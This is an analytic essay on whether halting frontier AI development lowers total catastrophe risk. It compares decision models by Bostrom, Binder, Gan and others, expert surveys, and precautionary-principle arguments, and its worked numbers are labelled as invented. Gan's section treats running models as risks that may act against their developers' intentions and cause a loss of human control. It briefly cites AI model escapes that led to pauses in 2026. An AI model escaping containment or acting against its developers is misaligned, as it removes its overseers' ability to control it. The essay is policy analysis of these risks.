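One claim that should stay on the list is that a halt binding only the United States would let a less careful developer take the lead. Foreign companies would keep working with or without a halt, so an analyst should count only the time they lead because the Americans stopped, and only the difference between their precautions and the Americans'. The harm would occur only if the halt outlasts the American lead, rivals keep advancing without American work to copy, and they take fewer precautions than the Americans would have.

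Given the estimates of the American lead, the first step is likely in a halt of several years but unlikely in one of three months. There is much less evidence about precautions. The claim overlaps with the fear that only careful developers would obey weak rules, so the analyst should merge the two where they describe the same catastrophe. AI companies have an interest in making this argument, but some of the strongest supporters of a halt accept it too. The claim belongs on the list for any long national halt, but it should count for less than the full risk of a foreign company building dangerous AI.

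The risk of a global police state, which Matthew Barnett warned about for halts of more than a few decades, shrinks much more. It requires that algorithms keep improving despite any research ban, that ordinary computers become dangerous, and that governments monitor everyone rather than let the halt lapse. If each step had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be about 34 per cent. If the halt lapsed instead, the harm would come from renewed AI development, which is already on the list.

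Some of the repression would also exist without a halt, in countries that are already autocracies. For a ten-year halt, the main remaining danger is that officials would abuse their powers over the specialists they monitored. An analyst considering a one-year pause can reasonably stop there, because more research on the police-state claim is unlikely to change the decision. That research would be worth the time for a treaty with no end date, because it could change whether to adopt one.

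## Comparing the two sides when estimates are available

After checking the list of risks, an analyst weighs them. Graham and Wiener give six factors for this: the probability and size of each harm, the number of people exposed to it, the certainty of the estimates, the type of harm, its distribution, and its timing.

Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and the number of people exposed gives an expected total. A 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, compared with 5 million for a 50 per cent chance of a war that kills 10 million.

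The other factors need more judgement. One estimate of 1 per cent can come from crash records and another from one person's opinion. When the evidence is weak, the analyst should try a wider range of values rather than lower the estimate, since the true figure could be higher or lower. To compare harms of different types, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each, as with chlorinated water. Who bears the risk also matters when a halt would protect one group by endangering another that never agreed to it.

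Timing matters if the analyst discounts later harms. At 3 per cent a year, a death in 30 years counts for about 41 per cent as much as a death today, and a death in 100 years for about 5 per cent. A high discount rate therefore makes both a distant catastrophe and the distant benefits of AI look small.

After these adjustments, by Wiener's basic rule, a halt lowers total risk only if it cuts the target risk by more than it adds in countervailing risks.

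### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that without a halt there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. If a halt holds, the chance falls to 6 per cent. If it fails, perhaps because one country leaves the treaty and the others rush to keep up, the chance rises to 13 per cent. Either way, disputes over enforcement add a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone.

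With a 60 per cent chance that the halt holds, the total risk is (0.6 × 6) + (0.4 × 13) + 1 = 9.8 per cent, slightly less than the 10 per cent risk of carrying on. With a 50 per cent chance the total is 10.5 per cent, so the halt makes things worse. The break-even value, at which the two options come out equal, is about 57 per cent. The general formula is

p = (F + C − N) / (F − H)

where N is the risk without a halt, H the risk if the halt holds, F the risk if it fails, and C the other risk it adds. Here that gives (13 + 1 − 10) / (13 − 6), or 4/7.

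The formula helps to show which disagreements matter. If a failed halt raised the risk to 11 per cent instead of 13, the halt would need only a 40 per cent chance of holding. If the figure stayed at 13 per cent but the added risk of war were 2 points instead of 1, the halt would need a 71 per cent chance. At 4 points, even a halt that was certain to hold would do no better than carrying on, because the added risk of war would cancel the gain.

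The gain in the first case is only 0.2 percentage points, but it amounts to 16 million expected deaths avoided. Delayed medicine could lead to more deaths than that. Suppose the halt lasts three years, and AI would eventually have prevented a tenth of the 62 million deaths that occur each year. The delay would then lead to about 19 million deaths, or 17 million after allowing for the 10 per cent chance that AI would have killed everyone instead.

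Counting years of life lost instead of deaths could make the halt the better option again, since most of those 17 million people would be old or ill. Whether it does depends on how long they would have lived if their treatments had arrived on time.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom counts years of life, and he thinks superintelligence could let people live much longer. In rich countries, about 0.07 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate that low, people could expect to live another 1 / 0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Without it, he estimates that the average person alive today has 40 years left.

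He then compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom's analogy is a patient with serious heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but so will the disease.

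The cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect 60 years after a successful launch, because AI cured some diseases but didn't stop ageing, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to two thirds.

An average also does not reflect people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. His later models allow for this by counting each extra year of life slightly less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. Applying that rate to the simple choice lowers the 97 per cent cut-off to about 93 per cent and the one-third cut-off to about 26 per cent. A mild dislike of risk therefore changes the cut-off much less than the assumption about how long people would live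 does.

Neither cut-off is much use to a regulator considering a temporary halt, because only a permanent ban gives up all the extra years. A five-year halt gives them up for the people who die during it, and it may make the eventual launch safer for everyone else.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for this. About 1 in 40 people die in each year of waiting, and meanwhile safety research lowers the danger of launching by a fixed proportion each year. The delay that gives people the longest life expectancy is

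t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which that chance falls. m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table shows the formula's results for some possible values.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
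|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk from AI starts high and falls slowly. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, researchers remove most of it in the first year, so there is little reason to wait longer. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, deaths from ordinary causes during the delay cancel out the gain from waiting, unless the initial risk is very high.

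If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the model is after nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 per cent. Waiting longer would lose more years of life to disease and old age than it saved. Anyone who finds a 19 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable has to reject one of the model's assumptions, most likely the assumption that only the years lived by people alive today matter.

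Other changes have smaller effects. Discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the best delay, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best delay would also be somewhat shorter.

The timing of safety research matters as well as its speed. A more detailed version of the model includes a "safety windfall", a burst of progress that Bostrom expects once AGI becomes possible. In this version, a short pause at that point is usually best. If people can also bring AGI forward, it is often best to do so. In one scenario, AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from now. These results depend on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has yet observed.

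He also models what happens when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The initial risk could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 per cent of the time. Such tests can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing, instead of setting a launch date in advance. This supports ending a halt when a condition is met, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

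All these models assume that someone can choose the launch date without side effects. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire but does not include them in the equations. If a model gives four years as the best delay, it therefore doesn't follow that a four-year ban is worth having. In the invented example, a halt with a 50% chance of holding raised the total risk, although a halt that held would have lowered it.

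### Whose survival counts

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Bostrom says openly that he leaves future generations for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that his calculations seem to support, and holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first.

Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore what people want. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He gives no survey to support this, and people's answers might depend a lot on how the question described the 1,000 years. His argument about consent doesn't rely on that guess. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement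 of a solid majority of the world's population. Surgeons, similarly, need a patient's permission even when the expected benefits of an operation outweigh its risks. Häggström points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom does consider people's concern for each other, arguing that grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are roughly balanced by young people who would hurry for their parents' sake. But this only covers relatives who are already alive. He also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, although he then sums it up in a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström's worry that politicians might take the paper as a guide seems reasonable, because a slogan is easier to repeat than a list of assumptions.

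A simpler model that Damon Binder published in 2021 shows how much the result depends on whom one counts. As Bostrom describes it, the model compares a one-off risk from launching superintelligence with a background risk of other catastrophes, which builds up for as long as people wait. The one-off risk is a step risk, which people incur by advancing to a stronger system, however long that takes, and the background risk is a state risk.

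If λ is the background risk per year and p(t) is the chance that a launch in year t ends in catastrophe, humanity's chance of coming through both is

e^(−λt) × (1 − p(t))

People should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p(t), grows by a larger percentage each year than the annual background risk. Suppose a year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 81 per cent, a proportional gain of 1.25 per cent. Waiting is then worthwhile if the background risk is 0.5 per cent a year, but launching now is better if it is 2 per cent.

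When the danger of launching falls steadily at rate r, the best time to launch is when that danger reaches λ / (λ + r). This is nearly the same as Bostrom's rule. The main difference is that Bostrom's λ is the chance that a person dies in a given year, while Binder's is the chance that humanity is destroyed. The table starts from a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

| What the background risk covers | Risk per year | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait |
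|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| Destruction of humanity, at an assumed 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Destruction of humanity by nuclear war alone | 0.001% | 0.01% | 81 years |

The nuclear figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites it in arguing for delay. The paper estimates that delaying superintelligence for a year would cut AI risk by about 1 per cent and add only 0.0001 per cent to the risk of extinction from natural causes. Including nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage doesn't change its conclusion.

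The paper's comparison holds only if the risks it leaves out, including human-made threats such as engineered pandemics, are small too. The 1 per cent gain from a year's delay is also an estimate, made well before the AI systems of 2026 existed.

The longest waits in the table are also questionable because they depend on two assumptions: that researchers keep cutting the risk by 10 per cent a year for decades, and that a halt can last that long without making anything else worse. An analyst can correct for the second assumption by adding the side effects of a halt to the model. Dangers that grow during the halt, such as a war over suspected cheating, raise λ and shorten the best delay. Dangers that arrive when development restarts, such as a compute overhang, raise p(t) and cancel some of the safety the delay was meant to provide.

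Better data can't settle whom to count. Governments put living citizens first in most of their spending, so Bostrom's narrower count is not unusual. But almost everyone considers the end of humanity worse than 8 billion separate deaths, and a person who gives future generations even a little weight will accept a longer delay than his models suggest.

### Danger from time and from progress

Binder and Bostrom treat all the danger from AI as coming from a single launch. In practice, companies train a series of models and run each one for months. Gan therefore includes both a state risk and a step risk from AI itself. The state risk comes from running a model of a given capability, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The step risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

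If a lab takes twice as long to reach each level of capability, it spends twice as long running each dangerous model, so its state risk doubles. Its step risk stays the same, because it still takes the same steps. Slowing down is therefore harmful unless something useful happens in the extra time. In Gan's model this is safety research, which lowers both kinds of risk for every later model:

monthly risk = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

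F is the capability of the lab's best model, h and k set the state and step risks at that capability, and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by about 0.69, the monthly risk halves.

Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project, including its forecast of 18 months from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In the group's example, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control during that period is 75 per cent, with about three quarters of the risk in the last three months. Gan also cites much lower estimates from other people. A forecasting group put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median AI researcher in surveys gave 5 to 10 per cent.

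#### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

Gan asks whether a regulator in the model can keep two promises at once. One is to hold the monthly risk below a cap, which works out at about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The other is to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

Safety research would have to halve the final model's monthly risk almost six times to bring it under the cap. A lab that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months available, 18 for normal development and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would not be enough, and no rule could bring the risk under the cap within the permitted delay.

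One policy does keep both if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. The lab spends the first year on safety research alone, then follows its normal development schedule 12 months late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can match its original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

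At the standard value for productivity, this learn-first policy leaves a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. At the lowest productivity at which the policy works, it leaves an 8 per cent chance.

Under the stricter policy, customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months, so they lose all the value of the first two years and 13 per cent of the value over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the standard value, a gentler version with 7.5 months of initial research would lose only 4.1 per cent over five years, though it would leave an 8 per cent risk. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the stricter policy would lose 43 per cent. Gan reports lost services and catastrophe risk separately, so the regulator still has to decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. That decision is easy when the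 risk falls from 75 to 8 per cent, but it would be harder if the initial risk were 5 per cent.

A monthly cap also gives less protection than it seems to. If the risk stayed at the three companies' combined cap of 4.9 per cent a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would reach 77 per cent. The learn-first policy does much better only because its risk stays far below the cap most of the time.

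#### An unmeasured number

Nearly all of these results depend on the productivity of safety research, which has not been measured. Gan derives his standard value from a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a system of independent risk assessments could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. He treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive research would have to be to produce the same result. On that calculation, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later risk. Gan himself says that this figure follows from the group's judgement.

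If safety research achieved nothing, some slowdowns would raise the chance of catastrophe. Compute floors that stretched the 18 months to 30 would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on research models would raise it by 16.8. The lag would add more risk because most of its delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

The model also assumes that lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. If half of what researchers learned became useless as capability rose, the learn-first policy would need the productivity of safety research to be higher than the standard value.

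Gan's main disagreement with Bostrom is about timing, since Bostrom prefers a late pause. Gan tests a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research into safety. With constant productivity and lasting knowledge, the best time to pause is right at the start, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. The start would still be best even if stronger models made research three times as productive by the end. A pause at month nine does better only if half the early knowledge is also lost, and it then leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 for an immediate pause. Waiting until month nine also leaves little time before a pause would do more harm than good. In the standard case, with safety research at its usual level, that point comes shortly before month 16, because a pause then keeps a dangerous model running when little development is left to make safer.

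The two models start at different points, which explains some of the disagreement. Bostrom's late pause comes once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, so he can treat the new system as fairly safe while researchers study it. Gan's lab keeps running its best model during a pause. Gan's objection to late pauses would be much weaker if a company could contain a powerful model and still learn from it. The escapes that led to OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that companies can't yet do this reliably.

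Gan also assumes that the rival never reacts to the pause, that the lab always obeys the rules, and that companies buy chips at the same rate whatever the regulator does. In the main version, he assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. That fits a future in which such an AI, still under control, helps make its successors safe, but it would badly understate the risk if the most dangerous models came afterwards.

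### Catching up after a pause

In Gan's model, the computing power that builds up during a halt can make a pause safer, although most lists of dangers include it. He considers a 12-month pause at the start in which researchers learn nothing. The lab keeps running its first model, which is fairly harmless, so waiting adds little danger. When the lab resumes development, it has four times as much computing power and moves through every later stage faster than it would have without the pause, so it spends less time running the most dangerous models. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, and the lab reaches the end only about five months late.

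The result also depends on when the pause begins. If it begins after about month 13, the model the lab keeps running is already dangerous, and the extra exposure to it outweighs the later reduction in risk.

The result also depends on Gan's assumption that step risk rises in proportion to speed. Suppose one advance in capability takes ten months and adds 1 point of risk a month, for a total of 10 points. If the lab makes the same advance in five months, the monthly risk doubles to 2 points but lasts half as long, so the total is still 10 and going faster adds no risk.

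Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the same question for technology in general. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the blog 2PM, they accept that merely bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged, but only while risk stays proportional to speed. If risk rises more steeply, faster growth increases the total. If doubling the speed in the example quadrupled the monthly risk, the lab would face 4 points a month for five months, or 20 points instead of 10.

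That could turn the benefit of catching up into a loss, as Gan acknowledges. This is the overhang worry in mathematical form. Risk may well rise steeply with speed, because a lab that moved twice as fast might have to skip some safety checks. How steeply it rises is as unknown as the productivity of safety research, but a regulator has some control over its effect. If the restart rules prevent a lab from going faster than it would have without the pause, the steepness no longer matters, but the lab also loses the benefit of getting through the dangerous stages quickly.

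Trammell and Aschenbrenner's wider conclusion is less favourable to halts. If any dangerous technology already exists, a society that stands still remains exposed to it. Many earlier models instead treated standing still as perfectly safe. Growth can lower risk by bringing protective technology sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety, so risk may rise for a time and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

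This result doesn't carry over directly to a halt on frontier AI. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the effects of an acceleration that affects all sectors alike. A halt would stop one technology and leave others free to advance, including vaccines, better sensors and perhaps narrow AI. They also allow that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if the speed itself is dangerous, and many supporters of a halt believe both are true of AI. Their result is more relevant to a halt long and broad enough to hold back economic growth as a whole.

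### What drives each answer

The models were built to answer different questions, so their results can't be averaged. The table lists the input that most affects each model's result.

| Model | Question | Most important input | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Does a halt lower total risk? | Chance that the halt holds | The halt lowers risk above 57% and raises it below |
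| Bostrom, now or never | Is a launch today better than none, for people now alive? | Length of life after a successful launch | Acceptable risk is 97% with 1,400 years and about 33% with 60 |
| Bostrom, timing | How long should people now alive wait? | Speed at which safety research cuts the risk | From a 50% risk, the best wait is zero at 1% a year, 9 years at 10% and under 2 years at 90% |
| Binder | When is humanity most likely to survive? | Background risk of extinction | With AI risk falling 10% a year, launch at about 0.9% if the background risk is 0.1% a year, and at about 9% if it is 1% |
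| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | Does a one-year delay lower extinction risk? | Size of the other threats that AI could remove | Delay helps if they are small |
| Gan | Can a regulator cap the risk without losing the lead? | Productivity of safety research | Impossible below 57% of the assumed value, possible from 69% |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Does faster progress raise total risk? | How steeply step risk rises with speed | Speed alone adds no step risk if the two are proportional, and adds some if the risk rises faster |

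## Comparing the two sides without probability estimates

Bostrom, Binder and Gan all need a starting estimate of the danger from AI, and their results change with it. Experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. People face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on probabilities for the outcomes that matter, or can't defend the ones they have. Several decision rules don't use probabilities, but each requires some other judgement instead.

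### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024 it asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent the year before, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

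Only about a tenth of the people invited to the survey replied, and they probably included too few researchers from frontier companies. The answers also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance to automating every occupation until 2098, although the two questions sound similar.

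Individuals disagree far more than these averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some estimates are for extinction, others include a permanent loss of power, and they cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). An earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

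Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but he also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Some critics reject such numbers altogether. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call such estimates "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them.

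Closer agreement would not prove that the estimates were right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than human experts gave. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

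Even an accurate answer to the survey question would not tell a regulator the risk of allowing development to continue, because researchers' estimates of what AI will do include the possibility that governments halt it. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 20 per cent without a halt and 4 per cent with one, and sees an even chance of a halt. The researcher would answer 12 per cent, which is not the risk of either course.

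A survey at a Harvard event came closer by adding the word "unimpeded" to the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. But people who choose to attend such events may be unusually worried, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the wording.

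*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two courses of action, neither of which is a halt. As MIT FutureTech defines them, one continues existing practices and the other adds "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, revising their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. IDM reports that they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but only five if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

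Estimates of the danger from a halt are much harder to find. Barnett and Scher give ratings of low, medium and high, without numbers. Matthew Barnett's figure of 10 to 50 per cent was the chance of long, open-ended restrictions, not the chance that they would end in catastrophe. Researchers' preferences don't provide an estimate either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Those who did may have thought the side effects were small, or large but worth accepting.

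### The symmetry objection

One argument for governments to halt the development of frontier AI is that nobody can put a defensible number on the chance that it kills everyone, so nobody can show that the chance is small enough to accept.

Critics can answer with the symmetry objection. Nobody can give a defensible estimate of the chance that a halt leads to nuclear war or a permanent police state, either. If an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe is always intolerable, governments may neither halt AI development nor let it continue.

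The objection defeats that rule, because governments have to either halt AI development or continue it, and a rule that forbids both doesn't help them choose. Applying the rule only to AI development would repeat the double standard that Margolis described.

However, the objection doesn't show that the two risks are equal. Suppose a hiker has to cross a river by one of two old footbridges and can't estimate the chance that either will collapse. If one has a cracked beam, the hiker still has a good reason to take the other. The risks would cancel out only if a halt added exactly as much risk as it removed, and nobody has measured either quantity.

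The objection also works against opponents of a halt. Someone who rejects a halt because its side effects are incalculable has to explain why the incalculable dangers of carrying on don't count. Supporters of either course need evidence that the two risks differ.

### When precaution forbids both courses

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument against the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the principle, in its strong form, forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates some risk. A regulator that requires long trials of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but leaves others untreated while the trials go on. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give clear advice only because people noticed some of the risks and overlooked the rest.

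In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson compared one version of the principle to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward made it worth believing in God. A standard reply is that some other god might punish exactly that belief. Similarly, if the mere possibility of a climate catastrophe justifies a treaty on emissions, then the mere possibility that the treaty would cause an economic collapse ending in nuclear war justifies rejecting it.

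Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), replied that this defeats only a careless version of the principle. Users must decide how much evidence of harm should trigger precaution, and then apply the same standard to harms from the precaution itself. Steel calls a precaution consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it would not also forbid it. If a version forbids every option, it probably requires too little evidence.

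The result of applying precaution to an AI halt depends heavily on how much evidence of harm is required. If an imaginable chain of events is enough, precaution rules out both halting and continuing. If only harms that have already happened count, neither human extinction nor a war over AI qualifies, so precaution gives no guidance.

An intermediate standard might require a credible mechanism with some evidence for its main steps. An AI catastrophe arguably meets it. For a global treaty, war over enforcement arguably does too, because Scher and colleagues provide for attacks on forbidden projects. That risk hardly applies to a one-year American pause, because Washington would have no foreign data centres to police. Steel's test could therefore allow the pause and forbid the treaty, unless the danger from less careful foreign developers also met the standard. Officials should set the standard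 before they see which course it favours.

Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), instead limited the cases in which precaution applies. He adapted conditions from the philosopher John Rawls for choosing the option with the least bad worst case:

- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
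- the other options could have unacceptable results;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

An AI halt meets the first condition fairly easily, but it is doubtful that it meets the second. Anyone who shares Bostrom's hope of a 1,400-year life cares a great deal about the possible gains, especially if the halt might become permanent.

The second and third conditions also assume that the cautious option guarantees a tolerable outcome. A halt that could realistically lead to nuclear war offers no such guarantee. A short pause with mild enforcement avoids most of that danger, but it leaves people exposed to AI catastrophe once development restarts. Gardiner's conditions therefore clearly support only a halt that makes the restart much safer without a catastrophic side effect.

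### Worst cases and regrets

A regulator who can't say how likely different scenarios are can still compare how halting and continuing would turn out in each one. Under the worst-case rule, the regulator picks the course whose worst result is less bad. Under the least-regret rule, the regulator measures how far each course falls short of the better one in each scenario, then picks the course whose largest shortfall is smaller.

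The numbers in this example are invented. Each percentage is the chance of catastrophe if a particular scenario turns out to be true, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each scenario is.

| Scenario | Risk if development continues | Risk with a halt | Regret from continuing | Regret from halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is dangerous and a halt helps | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 0 |
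| 2. AI is fairly safe and a halt backfires | 1% | 5% | 0 | 4 points |
| **Worst result in 1 and 2** | **30%** | **20%** | **10 points** | **4 points** |
| 3. Enforcing a halt leads to war | 1% | 30% | 0 | 29 points |
| **Worst result in 1, 2 and 3** | **30%** | **30%** | **10 points** | **29 points** |

With only the first two scenarios, the halt is the better option under both rules. If a critic adds the third, in which an attack on a suspected training site starts a war, the worst cases of the two options are equally bad, at 30 per cent. Continuing is then better under the least-regret rule, because halting could turn out 29 points worse than continuing.

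A supporter of the halt could respond with a fourth scenario, in which AI is so dangerous that the risk is 60 per cent if development continues and 20 per cent with a halt. The worst result of continuing is then 60 per cent and its largest regret is 40 points, so the halt is again the better choice under both rules. The verdict changes each time someone thinks of a more frightening scenario, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI or war.

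The worst-case rule also depends only on each option's worst result. Suppose continuing carried a risk of 21 per cent in the first scenario and 1 per cent in the second, while halting carried 20 and 19 per cent. The rule would lead to a halt, which would lower the risk by 1 percentage point in the first scenario but raise it by 18 in the second. The least-regret rule would lead to continuing.

Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would exclude the wildest scenarios, but deciding what is realistic already involves a rough judgement of probability. A rough judgement is sometimes enough to compare the two sides. If the regulator sets aside the second scenario, where less is at stake, the halt gains 10 points in the first and loses 29 in the third, so it lowers the overall risk if the first is more than 2.9 times as likely as the third. People who cannot agree on the probability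 of a war might still agree on whether it is that much less likely than a future in which AI is dangerous and a halt helps.

### What ranges can still settle

Ranges sometimes give an answer where single figures would be indefensible. Suppose, again for illustration, that a halt would cut AI risk by 5 to 20 per cent of its level and add between 0 and 1 percentage point of other catastrophic risk. The halt is certain to help only if the smallest possible cut is bigger than the largest possible addition. If R is the AI risk without a halt, in per cent, that means

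0.05 × R > 1

which is true when R is above 20 per cent.

| AI risk without a halt | AI risk removed | Other risk added | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 to 1 point | 0 to 1 point | Between 0.75 points higher and 1 point lower |
| 10% | 0.5 to 2 points | 0 to 1 point | Between 0.5 points higher and 2 points lower |
| 20% | 1 to 4 points | 0 to 1 point | Between no change and 4 points lower |
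| 30% | 1.5 to 6 points | 0 to 1 point | Between 0.5 and 6 points lower |

A halt can be the better choice even when the risk ranges for halting and continuing overlap. Suppose people agree only that the AI risk without a halt is between 25 and 40 per cent, and that the total risk with a halt is then between 20 and 39 per cent. The 39 per cent figure shouldn't be compared with the 25 per cent figure, because a halt leaves a 39 per cent risk only if continuing carries a 40 per cent risk. At every level of AI risk in the range, a halt lowers the total by at least a quarter of a percentage point and perhaps by as much as 8 points.

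Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues (2022), in *Solar Radiation Modification*, make the same point about proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. If scientists' ignorance affects their estimates for two strategies similarly, they may be able to tell which is safer without knowing how dangerous either is.

These ranges would settle the matter for only a minority of AI researchers. About a quarter of those in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 25 per cent or more. At the median of 10 per cent, the halt could help or harm. But the regulator would know what to investigate, because the threshold would fall from 20 to 10 per cent if research showed either that the halt adds at most half a percentage point of other risk or that it cuts AI risk by at least a tenth.

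The calculation also assumes that a halt reduces AI risk at least a little, which Belrose would dispute. If a halt might make an AI catastrophe more likely, because of a compute overhang or less careful rivals, the bottom of the range falls below zero, and no level of AI risk would guarantee that the halt helps. Whether a given halt would lower AI risk at all therefore matters more than how high that risk is.

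### Other differences between the two risks

**Reversibility.** Governments can usually lift a halt, but nobody can reverse human extinction. This favours a halt, but by less than it may seem, because a halt may prove hard to end and could also lead to permanent harm, such as a nuclear war or the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment. Some steps in continued development can also be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, although it can't recall one that it has published for anyone to download.

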